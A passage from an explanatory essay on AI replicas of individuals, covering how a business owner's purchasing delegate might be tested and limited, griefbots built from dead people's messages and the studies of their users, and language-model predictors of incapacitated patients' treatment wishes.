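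The 72.8% figure is probably too high for new decisions. It comes from survey questions on subjects that the records often covered, and the same records brought no improvement in games with real money. Survey scores also count every error equally, but a delegate's worst errors are likely to come on unusual offers, where the record helps least and the most money may be at stake. A supplier who learns how Ruth's delegate decides can also write offers to exploit it, which no survey question is designed to do.

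### Many delegates making the same mistake

Ruth's loss from a bad order is limited to that order. When thousands of people use delegates built on the same model, it matters most whether the delegates err in the same direction.

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a new bypass, which 5,500 of them support. Each sends a delegate that is right 72.8% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. The expected result is 5,500 × 0.728 + 4,500 × 0.272, or 5,228 votes in favour. The majority is smaller, but random mistakes would almost never reverse it. Now suppose the delegates are 94% accurate and make only 600 mistakes, but every mistake is a vote against the bypass on behalf of someone who supports it. The bypass then gets 4,900 votes and loses.

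Even random mistakes can be unfair if they are more common in some groups. In a vote between two options, delegates with accuracy a shrink a group's expected majority:

expected majority = (2a − 1) × true majority

At 72.8% accuracy, a group keeps 46% of its majority. At 65% it keeps 30%, so its members have about two-thirds as much influence as the same number of people with 72.8%-accurate delegates. Gudiño-Rosero tested six models, and all of them predicted the choices of conservatives and centrists less accurately than those of liberals, and the choices of people without a college education less accurately than those of graduates, even after training on equal numbers from each group. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may have smaller gaps between groups. But switching to another model may not help, since all six were less accurate for the same groups.

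The organisers could look for an error shared across delegates by asking a few hundred randomly chosen users to vote in person and comparing their votes with their delegates'. In the study by Wang and colleagues, real answers were much more useful for correcting a model's average error than for reducing the number of people a survey needed. That makes comparing real answers with a model's more promising for checking a delegated vote than for cutting the cost of a survey.

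### Checks on a delegate

Ruth's delegate should first be tested on past offers that the builder kept out of its record. *Work Agents* recommends using cases that the person decided from comparable information, and comparing the delegate with a simpler system given only the person's preferences. Ruth's simpler system could be a page of rules such as "no roses before March". If the rules do as well as the delegate, she should use them instead.

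A delegate that makes no mistakes on n past decisions could still have an error rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 80 correct decisions, the limit is 3.7%, which justifies letting the delegate act without asking if a mistake would be at most 27 times as bad as having to ask. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct decisions in a row, and even then the result applies only to offers like those in the trial.

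The delegate should ask Ruth when the rule requires it or when the record contains nothing on the subject. It should also ask before doing anything she can't reverse, such as signing a lease or ending a contract, however confident it is. Ruth can make mistakes less harmful as well as less likely. A spending cap limits how much money she can lose, and if suppliers let her cancel within a day, she will lose little from most mistakes beyond the time it takes to notice them.

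Suppliers should know that they are dealing with a delegate, what it may agree to, and when an answer is an inference rather than something Ruth has said. Bonagiri and colleagues would limit the delegate's authority to a stated purpose and let the person it represents revoke that authority. Permission to draft emails, for example, should not become permission to accept contracts.

A log should list each act, the permission for it and the part of the record it relied on. Then, if Ruth corrects an entry in the record, she can find the orders that were based on it. Habermolt's users can't easily do this. Ruth also needs something to prompt her to check the log. Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about the action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. But the model compares the action with the agent's notes, so it can't detect a mistake in the notes. If a similar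 email to Ruth also included a few actions chosen at random, she might find such mistakes, and she could estimate how often the delegate goes wrong.

Finally, the delegate's authority should expire. Ruth's prices and suppliers change every season, so it should probably last at most a year before she repeats the trial on recent decisions. If she doesn't renew it, the delegate should go back to drafting replies for her to send.

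## Building a chatbot from a dead person's messages

Most checks on Ruth's delegate depend on Ruth, who can read its log, correct its record and withdraw its authority. The person a griefbot imitates is dead and can do none of this. The builder has only what that person left behind, and the mourner who talks to the bot often also chooses what goes into it and judges whether it is a good likeness.

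### From Fredbot to Doubao

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made Fredbot from letters and other papers left by his father, Fred. It answers the family's questions only with exact quotations from those papers (Morris and Brubaker, 2024, *Generative Ghosts*). Fredbot can't invent a sentence, but it can still mislead, because a remark Fred made about one job may turn up in answer to a question about another.

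After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in an accident, Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on his text messages so that it could write new ones in his style. She released the bot to the public, and Mazurenko's friends and family had mixed reactions. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) dates the bot to 2016 and reports that its code allegedly became the basis of Replika, a popular companion app.

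Project December made this much easier. The website let customers create a chatbot of anyone, and it ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, so nobody had to train a separate network for each person. It became widely known in 2021 through the story of Joshua Barbeau, who had used it to talk to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. OpenAI then cut off the site's access to GPT-3, citing concern about bots that imitate real people without their explicit consent. Project December switched to its own models and still offers to "simulate the dead" for a small fee.

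Many mourners now use a general chatbot instead of a specialist service. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a griefbot for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general chatbot from ByteDance, sometimes alongside other software. Specialist services charge from a few dollars for a session of text chat to thousands for a custom video avatar. Spitale and Germani report that some Chinese firms turn a photograph into a simple talking avatar for 20 yuan, about three dollars.

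### What the model receives and what it invents

A griefbot's archive may include the dead person's text messages, emails, social media posts, letters and voice recordings. The builder can put the messages in the prompt or fine-tune a model on them, as with any replica. If the archive is very long, software can search it each time the mourner writes and add only the most relevant messages to the prompt. Some griefbots have no archive, only a description the mourner typed.

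Suppose Helen uploads four years of texts from her late husband, Martin. In most of them he says he is running late or asks whether they need milk, because the couple discussed everything else at home. Helen asks the bot how he felt at their daughter's wedding. His only message from that day reads "Is there parking?" The model can learn from the texts how Martin spelled and joked, but not how he felt that afternoon. It writes a warm reply about how proud he was, perhaps adding that he had to step outside during the speeches. Helen was busy with the guests, so she can't be sure whether he did.

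Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies the ethics of these services, explains in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones* that a griefbot's replies are predictions of how the person would react in a given context. That is a fair description of a reply about whether Martin would have liked a new film, but it fits a reply about a memory less well. If the griefbot says he stepped outside when he stayed in his seat, its reply is false, however plausible it is.

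A replica's true statements can also do harm. Morris and Brubaker imagine a model that correctly infers from a man's messages that he was gay, and tells relatives he had hidden it from all his life. Builders may prevent some of this harm by instructing the model not to mention particular secrets, but they can't do that for secrets they don't know about.

### Choices in the design

A builder has much better options if the person is still alive. HereAfter AI, which grew out of a "Dadbot" that the journalist James Vlahos made of his dying father, interviews its customers about their own lives. Another service, Re;memory, films and interviews the customer over seven hours. These customers know what they are agreeing to and can correct the bot's mistakes about them. The builder can also test the bot properly against them, which is impossible after they die. But people who record themselves for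 their grandchildren will probably leave out much that their text messages would have shown.

The builder also chooses whether the bot speaks as the dead person ("I loved the beach") or about them ("She loved the beach"). Morris and Brubaker call these reincarnation and representation. A third-person bot keeps reminding the user that it is not the dead person, and it can say "I don't know how she felt about that" without seeming to have lost its memory.

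The builder also has to decide whether the bot should change over time. A fixed bot has no information about a grandchild born after the funeral, while one that learns can ask about the child by name. But the more it learns, the more of its conversation concerns things the person never lived to see. If the software saves the bot's replies as memories, a story it invented in March can also become part of the record the model reads in June. Morris and Brubaker raise the harder case of a bot of a dead child, which would either stay the age at which the child died or grow up into a person who never existed.

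Finally, a griefbot may shut down against its user's wishes or keep running after she wants it to stop. A company can go bankrupt or raise its prices, and Morris and Brubaker use the term "second death" for the grief that may follow. OpenAI's action against Project December shows how easily a supplier can cause a second death. In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska asks companies to develop sensitive procedures for retiring or deleting bots. It would also help if the bot never wrote first, because a notification from a dead husband during a work meeting takes away the widow's choice of when to think about him.

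### Testing a replica of someone who has died

A dead person can't fill in a questionnaire or repeat it two weeks later, so there are no answers to compare a griefbot's with and no measure of how consistently the person would have answered. Instead, a mourner judges the bot. A wife or daughter, for example, knew the dead man only in that relationship, never saw what he wrote to his brother, and usually hopes the bot will succeed.

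A user's corrections also change the bot. One of Li and Lan's interviewees thought her bot didn't sound like her father and told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A correction like this stays in the conversation and influences later replies. It makes the bot more like her father if she remembers him accurately, and otherwise more like the father she misremembers or would have preferred. She will find the bot more convincing either way. Another interviewee attributed his bot's memory lapses to his uncle's age, so even its mistakes could make it seem more like his uncle.

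Some testing is still possible. The builder can hold back the last few months of messages, as with Ruth's recent offers, and compare the bot's replies with the ones the person sent. A relative who hasn't used the bot can also look at pairs of messages, one real and one generated, and try to pick the real one. With 40 pairs, someone guessing would get about 20 right, and any score from 14 to 26 could easily be luck.

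Both tests cover only what the person put in writing. A bot that passes them can imitate Martin's texts about parking and still be wrong about the wedding. To check how readily the bot makes up memories, Helen could ask it about events that never happened, such as a holiday in Lisbon, and count the replies that treat them as real. This takes ten minutes and needs no answers from Martin, though she may not want to do it.

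A family could also measure how much the user shapes the bot. Two sisters could each take a copy built from the same archive of their mother's messages, talk to it for a month and correct it as they pleased, then ask both copies the same questions. If the copies disagreed much more than two fresh copies do, the extra disagreement would come from the sisters' conversations and corrections.

### The Colorado study

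For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a close relative or friend and were willing to talk to an AI version of that person. Ten chose a grandparent. Only two had lost the person within the past year, and two others had lost them more than 20 years earlier.

Participants described the dead person's character and way of speaking in a short survey and at the start of the session. A researcher gave these descriptions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then relayed messages between the model and a Zoom chat, lightly editing the replies. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. Each participant talked to a first-person bot and a third-person bot for about 20 minutes each, in varying order, and then discussed the two with the researchers.

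Most participants preferred the first-person bot, which they found more immediate and comforting. One woman said that talking to it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". The paper is inconsistent about whom she had lost, giving her grandmother in a table, her mother in one passage and her sister in another. Several people addressed even the third-person bot as "grandma" or "grandpa".

CU Boulder's own account, *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, overstates the preference by describing it as holding "across the board". The paper gives no count and includes exceptions. One woman preferred the third-person bot because the other was "almost too real" and felt more like impersonation. Another found the third-person bot more like her grandmother, who had always talked at her instead of having a conversation.

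The bots sometimes made up facts about the dead. Participants mostly didn't seem to mind this, but they minded much more when a bot used words the dead person wouldn't have used. One man nearly ended the session when the bot imitating his stepfather called him "champ", which his stepfather would never have done. He told the researchers he couldn't get back into the conversation afterwards. A woman whose grandmother used to call her "mija" noticed that the bot added other Spanish endearments, but she carried on. People also disliked long replies that read like emails.

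Manning and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. This may be true, but wrong words were much easier to notice in this study than wrong facts. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or had never known, so they couldn't spot many of the errors, but anyone would notice if a bot imitating their stepfather called them by the wrong name. A fairer test would be to tell participants afterwards which of the bot's stories were false and ask whether they still didn't mind.

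A reply can also feel personal without containing any information about the person. One participant's bot asked her, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" She was struck by the question and wondered where it had come from, though it would suit almost anybody who has looked after other people during a bereavement. In a survey test, a generic guess like this would not raise the replica's score above the common-answer baseline, but here it was one of the most convincing things the bot wrote.

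The main limitation is that these bots worked from mourners' descriptions, not from the dead people's messages. A participant who recognised her grandmother was responding to GPT-4's version of what she had just told the researchers. A bot built from the grandmother's messages might reproduce her phrases more accurately, but it might also bring up opinions and quarrels that the participant had left out. The study doesn't show how mourners would react to that.

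The study also can't establish long-term effects, because each participant had only one session and the researchers didn't measure grief before or after it. According to CU Boulder, all 16 participants said they would use the technology again. That shows they liked the experience, as one might expect of volunteers.

### How users rebuild their memories

Li and Lan's interviewees had used their bots for one month to two years, and half had used them for more than six months. Their accounts suggest one way a griefbot could gradually change its user's memory of the dead.

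People leave things out when they build these bots. One woman gave her bot her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but nothing she thought would shame the family. The bot can only repeat and elaborate on what she selected. Another interviewee felt that chatting had strengthened her memories of her grandmother, many of which had been vague, but the memories that grow stronger are the ones she chose to type in. A third woman said she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to become like that.

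The bot may also add memories. The woman who had left out the family's shame showed her bot an old photograph, and it replied that the day had been windy and that she had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck. She didn't remember this, and couldn't decide whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up.

She did at least ask herself the question. Li and Lan infer that real and generated memories become harder to tell apart over time, but they relied on interviews and didn't check any memory against other evidence. They also had no comparison group, which matters because mourners without chatbots idealise the dead too. The scarf is more worrying than the forgotten sternness, because a photograph album also tends to leave out quarrels but doesn't add pictures of things that never happened.

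An experiment could measure the effect of using a bot on mourners' memories. Researchers would ask mourners to write down what they remembered of 20 events before they started using the bot, and again three months later. They would compare the changes with those of mourners who had spent the same time looking through photographs. The researchers could also search the chat logs for details that appeared only in the second account.

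### Do griefbots help people grieve?

The case for griefbots starts from the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that a lasting inner relationship with the dead is a normal part of mourning. Spitale and Germani cite earlier research in which nearly 96% of people kept up such a bond, for instance through dreams or by talking at a grave. On this view, a chatbot is another way to maintain a bond that nearly everyone already keeps up.

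Morris and Brubaker point out that this comparison is limited because a grave, unlike a chatbot, doesn't reply. A widow at a graveside imagines what her husband would say, and that effort may be part of what helps her. The 96% figure therefore shows that talking to the dead is normal, but it isn't evidence that a machine should reply.

Mourners report that these bots comfort them. One of Li and Lan's interviewees had confided in a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend told her that what was done was done and she had to move forward. A mourner can talk to a bot about the death at any hour and as often as she likes. Another interviewee felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the bot, "it felt like she was forgiving me", although the interviewee knew it wasn't real. Most of the 26 interviewees reported emotional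 relief, but Li and Lan recruited them on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and anyone who had tried a griefbot for a week and hated it would not have qualified.

In *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026) argue that griefbots might work better with a therapist present. They use a model in which healthy grieving alternates between facing the loss and rebuilding a life without the person. Someone who gets stuck in either one has a higher risk of prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for severe grief that lasts at least six months or a year, depending on the diagnostic manual. A therapist could notice when the bot was keeping a patient stuck and stop using it.

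Hatherley and colleagues propose two uses for griefbots in therapy. One is to add a griefbot to the "empty chair" exercise, in which a patient talks to a dead person as if they were sitting there. The other is to treat making the bot as art therapy, like putting together a scrapbook. The second seems safer, because the patient could benefit from choosing the letters and deciding what the dead person was like even if the finished bot was poor. In the first, the bot generates the replies that the patient would otherwise imagine. Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that either use works or is safe, and they call for research to find out.

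They argue in part that users treat the conversation as make-believe, like a theatre audience, and don't really think they are talking to the dead. Barbeau, for example, said he knew intellectually that it wasn't his fiancée, but that emotions aren't intellectual. Users can start to believe the pretence, though. Rebecca Nolan was building a bot of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying. She had been wary of the project from the start, yet part of her thought that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

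The most common worry is dependence. Nora Lindemann, a technology ethicist quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?*, fears that users won't have to adjust to a world without the dead person. Participants in Colorado worried about this too, more often for their relatives than for themselves. One woman thought her brother could become addicted to asking a bot why the death had happened. These are predictions, and neither the Colorado study nor Li and Lan's interviews show how many users become dependent.

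Li and Lan found that when a bot made an obvious mistake, the illusion broke and users stepped back to think about what they were doing. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, which could remove one of the things that now limit dependence.

Commercial pressure could make this worse. A company that charges by the month earns more from customers who can't stop using the bot, and it can see which replies bring them back. Spitale and Germani also worry that bots might slip advertisements into conversations, or that firms might make a bot of someone's grandfather uninvited and then offer the family a subscription. They give no example of a griefbot company doing either. The incentive is obvious, but there is less evidence of harm than there is for altered memory, which at least some users have described themselves.

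According to Spitale and Germani, Lindemann proposes treating griefbots as experimental therapeutic devices and requiring proof that they are safe and effective before people use them widely. To provide that proof, researchers would need to run a trial that randomly assigned recently bereaved people to a griefbot, to writing letters to the dead person or to ordinary support, and measure their grief for at least a year. Until researchers run such a trial, we can reasonably believe users who say that a conversation comforted them, but we can't reasonably conclude that a year of such conversations would comfort them too.

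### Who may build one

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish between the data donor, whose data go into the bot; the data recipient, who holds those data after the donor's death; and the service interactant, who talks to the bot. They want both the donor and the interactant to consent, although in practice a builder often needs only the data.

Helen received Martin's texts and is also the person who will talk to the chatbot, so nobody else has to agree before she uploads them. Permission to read a message isn't obviously permission to generate new ones, though Helen may feel that the texts are hers to use because Martin sent them to her. Spitale and Germani make the same point about diaries. Someone might happily leave a diary to their family but not want an AI to produce further statements in their name.

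The roles can also belong to different people. A dying father may record himself for a service and leave his son a bot that the son never asked for and feels guilty about ignoring. Fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an avatar of him from public material. He had not agreed to it, and the fans did not ask his parents, who said that the video "exposed scars".

Spitale and Germani propose that a griefbot is acceptable only if it follows from an informed decision the person made while alive. It should also preserve what the person left and not simulate new memories, a condition that would allow something like Fredbot but not much else. These requirements would protect the dead well, but they would have ruled out the Roman bot and Barbeau's conversations. They would also exclude most people who die suddenly, whose families may have the most left to say.

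Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would accept the next of kin's permission as a minimum, according to Spitale and Germani. That is more practical, but relatives can disagree, and whoever has the phone may go ahead without the others' consent. It seems sensible to require more permission as the audience grows. A widow who talks privately to a bot made from messages sent to her affects few other people. If she publishes it, the dead man will appear to say new things to strangers, so she should have obtained his agreement before he died. She should do neither if he clearly refused while he was alive.

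### The law

Recital 27 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy regulation, excludes dead people's data, although member states may make their own rules. When Martin dies, the regulation stops protecting him, but it still protects Helen and the living friends he wrote about, so a company that processes his texts has duties to them. The EU's AI Act also requires chatbot providers to tell users that the product isn't human, starting on 2 August 2026 according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

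Some American laws protect the dead more directly, but they mainly cover the famous. California's AB 1836, in force since 2025, lets heirs sue over unauthorised digital replicas in films and sound recordings if the dead person's name, voice or likeness had commercial value. It doesn't seem to cover a text chatbot of somebody's grandmother.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closer to addressing griefbots. Article 2, as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services offered to the public in China that use AI to imitate a natural person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction. Commercial griefbots do this, and the definition doesn't require the imitated person to be alive, so the rules very probably apply to them.

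China's rules don't cover services without ongoing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes, so they probably exempt an avatar that only reads out a fixed message. A general assistant such as Doubao is harder to classify because most people use it for ordinary tasks, but a few tell it to act as their grandmother.

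Where the rules apply, companies must carry out safety assessments and take measures against addiction, with extra protection for minors and elderly users. Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that companies may not offer virtual relatives to anyone under 18, which would presumably rule out a bot of a dead mother for her 12-year-old son. Nowaczyk-Basińska also wants age limits, because a young child may not understand what the bot is.

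All these provisions protect the person who uses the bot, and none addresses whether the dead person agreed to it. China's internet regulator published separate draft rules on "digital humans" in April. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) introduces them with the example of Zhang Xinyu, who had an avatar made that looks and sounds like her late father. The fans' avatar of Qiao Renliang appeared in a video, not in a continuing conversation, so the July rules would probably not have helped his parents. Rules on avatars are better suited to their complaint.

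## Deciding for someone who can no longer be asked

When a patient can't decide about treatment, doctors usually ask a relative to decide. In many countries the relative has to use substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides into a factual question and a moral claim. The factual question is what the patient would decide if she were in her present condition but still able to decide. The moral claim is that others ought to follow that decision, even if they would choose differently for her. A replica could help only with the factual question. If nobody can answer that question, doctors and relatives generally turn to her best interests, meaning whatever would do most for her overall well-being.

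An advance directive is a document in which someone states beforehand which treatments they would accept, or names a person to decide for them. Most people never write one, and those who do can't foresee every illness. A clear wish may also not reach the people treating the patient. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in several hospitals in which patients' stated wishes agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

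Some directives misstate the person's wishes from the start. For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) sat in on planning consultations in Taiwan, where a social worker told them about someone who had said nothing during the session and then asked for every treatment. The family were shocked, and when they questioned the person afterwards, they learned that the person wanted to die with dignity. The person then signed a new directive.

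### How well relatives predict

*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them, mostly relatives, tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time.

Earp and colleagues describe relatives as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear what to do. The relatives' 68% accuracy is a fair improvement on a coin toss, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But if 70% of patients would refuse a particular treatment, a stranger could be right more often than the relatives by predicting refusal for everyone. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show how much relatives know about the individual patient.

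According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), talking beforehand about a person's wishes may not make relatives' predictions significantly more accurate, though relatives who have had these conversations are less likely to say that they don't know.

### Group predictors and personal predictors

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about hypothetical illnesses and record traits such as age, religion, education and marital status. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar traits would most likely want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) lists all four traits among those associated with treatment preferences.

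In 2024, Earp and colleagues instead proposed a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writings and records. They also suggest asking people about treatment at routine check-ups, or having them play a game that forces trade-offs, such as between avoiding pain and living longer. Developers could train the model more times on medically relevant material than on purchase records. If the patient has left too little material, relatives could answer questions about her.

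A predictor of this kind could help most when a patient has no relatives, or none who have seen her for years. It might also relieve a daughter who would otherwise feel solely responsible for her father's death. Unlike the group predictor, it wouldn't be limited to the situations covered by a survey. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* also discusses a suggestion that the model could fill in a draft advance directive while the person can still correct it. This seems the safest use, because the person checks every prediction before anyone acts on it.

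The case for accuracy is weaker. *The Enduring Promise* cites the Stanford replicas' 85% and says that a medical predictor with similar accuracy would be much better than most relatives. But this figure is normalised accuracy, and the same replicas' plain accuracy was 65.6% in the later rerun. Even the plain figure isn't directly comparable with the relatives' 68%, because many survey questions have more than two answers.

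### What researchers have tested

Earp and his co-authors had still not tested a detailed prototype in April 2026. The closest test comes from a group that includes two critics of their proposal. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One statistical model used demographic data, another added the sort of data found in health records, and a third used more information about individual preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

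Even the demographic model beat the partners, so the result supports the older group predictor at least as much as the personalised one. The 70.6%, like the relatives' 68%, is hard to judge without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. None of the models used participants' messages or emails, and the participants were answering a survey question about a hypothetical cardiac arrest.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on people who could still disagree with it. Fifteen adults in Singapore told GPT-4o which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each one, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation and then saw the model's recommendation.

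Participants agreed with the model on 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and accepted the recommendation after reading the model's reasons, so the model had matched only 56 of their original choices, or 74.7%. Predicting that everyone would choose the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53, and a difference of three decisions could easily be luck.

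Nolan and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, had three experts rate a model's treatment recommendations in 50 simulated scenarios. The recommendations averaged 3.58 out of 5 for how well they reflected the patient's documented values. The study tested whether a model can apply values that somebody has already written down, which is easier than finding them in years of messages.

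*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that no AI surrogate was in clinical use in late 2025. Ahmad is planning a test on patient data from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. He told Ars Technica, in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025), that he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. He hopes for about two-thirds accuracy, roughly how often relatives predict a patient's wishes correctly. Checking only survivors could bias the results, because patients who recover may differ from those who don't, and a serious illness may change what they say they wanted before it.

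### Objections and replies

Some philosophers argue that a correct prediction doesn't respect a patient's autonomy unless it reflects her own reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a husband reports that his wife recently told him she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors don't ignore him just because he can't explain her reasons. A model could also give its evidence. *The Enduring Promise* imagines one citing a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke.

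The comparison with the husband works only when the model, too, has found something the patient said. An email is useful because the family can read it and judge how seriously the patient meant it. But a model can make a generic guess and then find a quotation to support it, so the citation doesn't prove that the email led to the prediction.

It is also unclear what the model should predict. A patient who is terrified of needles might refuse an intravenous drug even if it fits everything else she wants from life. *The Enduring Promise* says that the predictor should follow her deeper values and not the refusal. This standard is close to her considered preference, but the proposed tests compare predictions with the choices people say they would make. A predictor that correctly discounted her fear of needles would score lower on such a test.

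Another problem is that hospital staff write the medical records, which, as Ahmad points out, reflect the institution's view and often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. A note that a patient "declined treatment" may not mention that the clinic was two hours away. Supporters can reply that a personalised model would give more weight to the patient's own words, and Ahmad also expects models built from one patient's data to do much better. But if a patient left few words of her own, the model would have to rely on the hospital's notes and its own general training.

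Errors may also be more common for some groups than others. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which Ahmad links to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on the orders can't distinguish mistrust from a real wish for treatment. Making it recommend the orders equally often for every group wouldn't solve this, because it would also erase real differences. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias by ethnicity, age and diagnosis in GPT-4o's answers to a substantial proportion of the study's questions. The researchers wrote those questions to provoke bias and tested a model that is now old, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would give biased answers in a hospital.

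*I Wish I Knew* reports that relatives' accuracy doesn't appear to vary much with the demographics of either the patient or the relative. A predictor could therefore beat relatives on average and still predict some patients' wishes less accurately than their families do now. This weakens the reply that relatives are biased too. A better reply is that developers can measure accuracy separately for each group, and hospitals can refuse to use the predictor where relatives do better.

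Finally, relatives may defer to the predictor. Critics worry that distressed relatives will find a direct answer hard to resist, or will feel that they have to justify disagreeing with it. *The Enduring Promise* replies that families could choose not to use the predictor, and that disagreeing with it might help them notice when they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's. The paper also says that people, rather than the predictor, should remain responsible for the decision.

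The Singapore study gives some support to this worry. The model contradicted a participant's earlier choice in 19 cases, and in nine of these the participant then agreed with the model. These people were the best authority on their own lives, so a son guessing what his mother would want would probably be easier to sway. Hospitals could at least ask each relative to write down a prediction, with reasons, before anyone sees the model's.

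### What one patient's record supports

Irene, who is 74, is unconscious after a severe stroke. Her son and daughter have to tell the doctors whether she would want resuscitation if her heart stopped. She left no advance directive. In messages to friends she praised independence, and in one she wrote that she would sooner live in a shed than have someone cut up her dinner. Her chart lists a hip replacement in 2019, hospital treatment for pneumonia in 2021 and a course of chemotherapy that she stopped early in 2023. Neither the messages nor the chart mentions resuscitation.

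| Inference | Support in the record |
|---|---|
| She valued managing on her own | Strong, because she said so often and to several people |
| She would accept surgery to keep walking | Fair, because she once did |
| She put comfort before survival when she stopped chemotherapy | Weak, because side effects, cost or a doctor's advice could also explain it |
| She would rather die than depend on others | Weak, because a joke about a shed isn't a choice between care and death |
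| She would refuse resuscitation | None without a prognosis |

The value Irene placed on independence could be a reason to accept or refuse resuscitation. It might give her back the life she praised if the doctors expect her to go home and look after herself, but she would have a reason to refuse it if she would need constant care. Her children should therefore ask about the likely outcome before they ask what she would have wanted.

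Even then, her old messages may mislead them. According to an interview in Harvard Gazette (2025), some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it, so Irene might have adapted to needing help with her dinner. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably.

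A replica built from Irene's record would probably still answer, perhaps that she would never want to be a burden. That answer could come from what people in general say. In one study cited by *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, most seriously ill patients rated needing care from others as no better than death. The family can compare the replica's answer with that of a model given only Irene's age, sex and diagnosis, like the generic garden-centre owner in Ruth's test. They can also change the prognosis in the question. If the replica predicts refusal even when Irene would recover fully, it isn't using what she said about independence.

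*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues for a more modest tool. The tool would search Irene's messages and show her children the relevant ones, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment, and leave the decision to them. It would find the shed message and nothing about resuscitation, so the children would know how little evidence they had, which a replica's fluent answer would hide.

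How sure they need to be depends on which mistake is worse. Ahmad argues that wrongly withholding resuscitation is worse than wrongly attempting it, because nobody can undo a death, while doctors and family can still review treatment if the patient survives. Let p be the probability that Irene would refuse, and suppose that wrongly withholding is k times as bad as wrongly attempting. Withholding is then the better choice only when

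(1 − p) × k < p, which means p > k / (k + 1)

If k is 9, the family needs to be more than 90% sure that Irene would refuse. A prediction with a 70.6% chance of being right would be enough only if k were below 2.4. People disagree about k because some dread surviving with severe brain damage more than dying too soon. Irene's own view of k should count if anyone knows it.

### A funeral, a house and forgiveness

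A replica of a dead person raises the same problem of evidence, and the family may be more attached to its answers. Spitale and Germani worry about users who give a griefbot's replies the dead person's authority and make life decisions "because my AI mom said so".

Suppose Helen asks a bot replica of her late husband, Martin, whether he wanted a burial or a cremation. If he once texted her after an uncle's cremation that he would like the same, she should follow the text. If he never mentioned the subject and the bot answers that he wanted a woodland burial, that answer is only a guess. Helen may still choose a woodland burial, but she should tell the family that the choice is hers.

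An estate needs stricter rules because one relative's gain is often another's loss. A will generally has to meet legal formalities, such as a signature and often witnesses, and a sentence that software writes after the death meets none of them. Martin's letters might help a court interpret an unclear will, but a bot's summary of them adds no evidence, and a daughter who has spent a year correcting the bot may have shaped its output about who should get the house. The family should go back to the letters and not use the bot to make decisions about the estate.

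A replica of Martin can't forgive his brother for him, because forgiveness is something a person does. The replica may correctly predict that Martin would have forgiven his brother, and the prediction may comfort the brother, even though Martin didn't forgive him.

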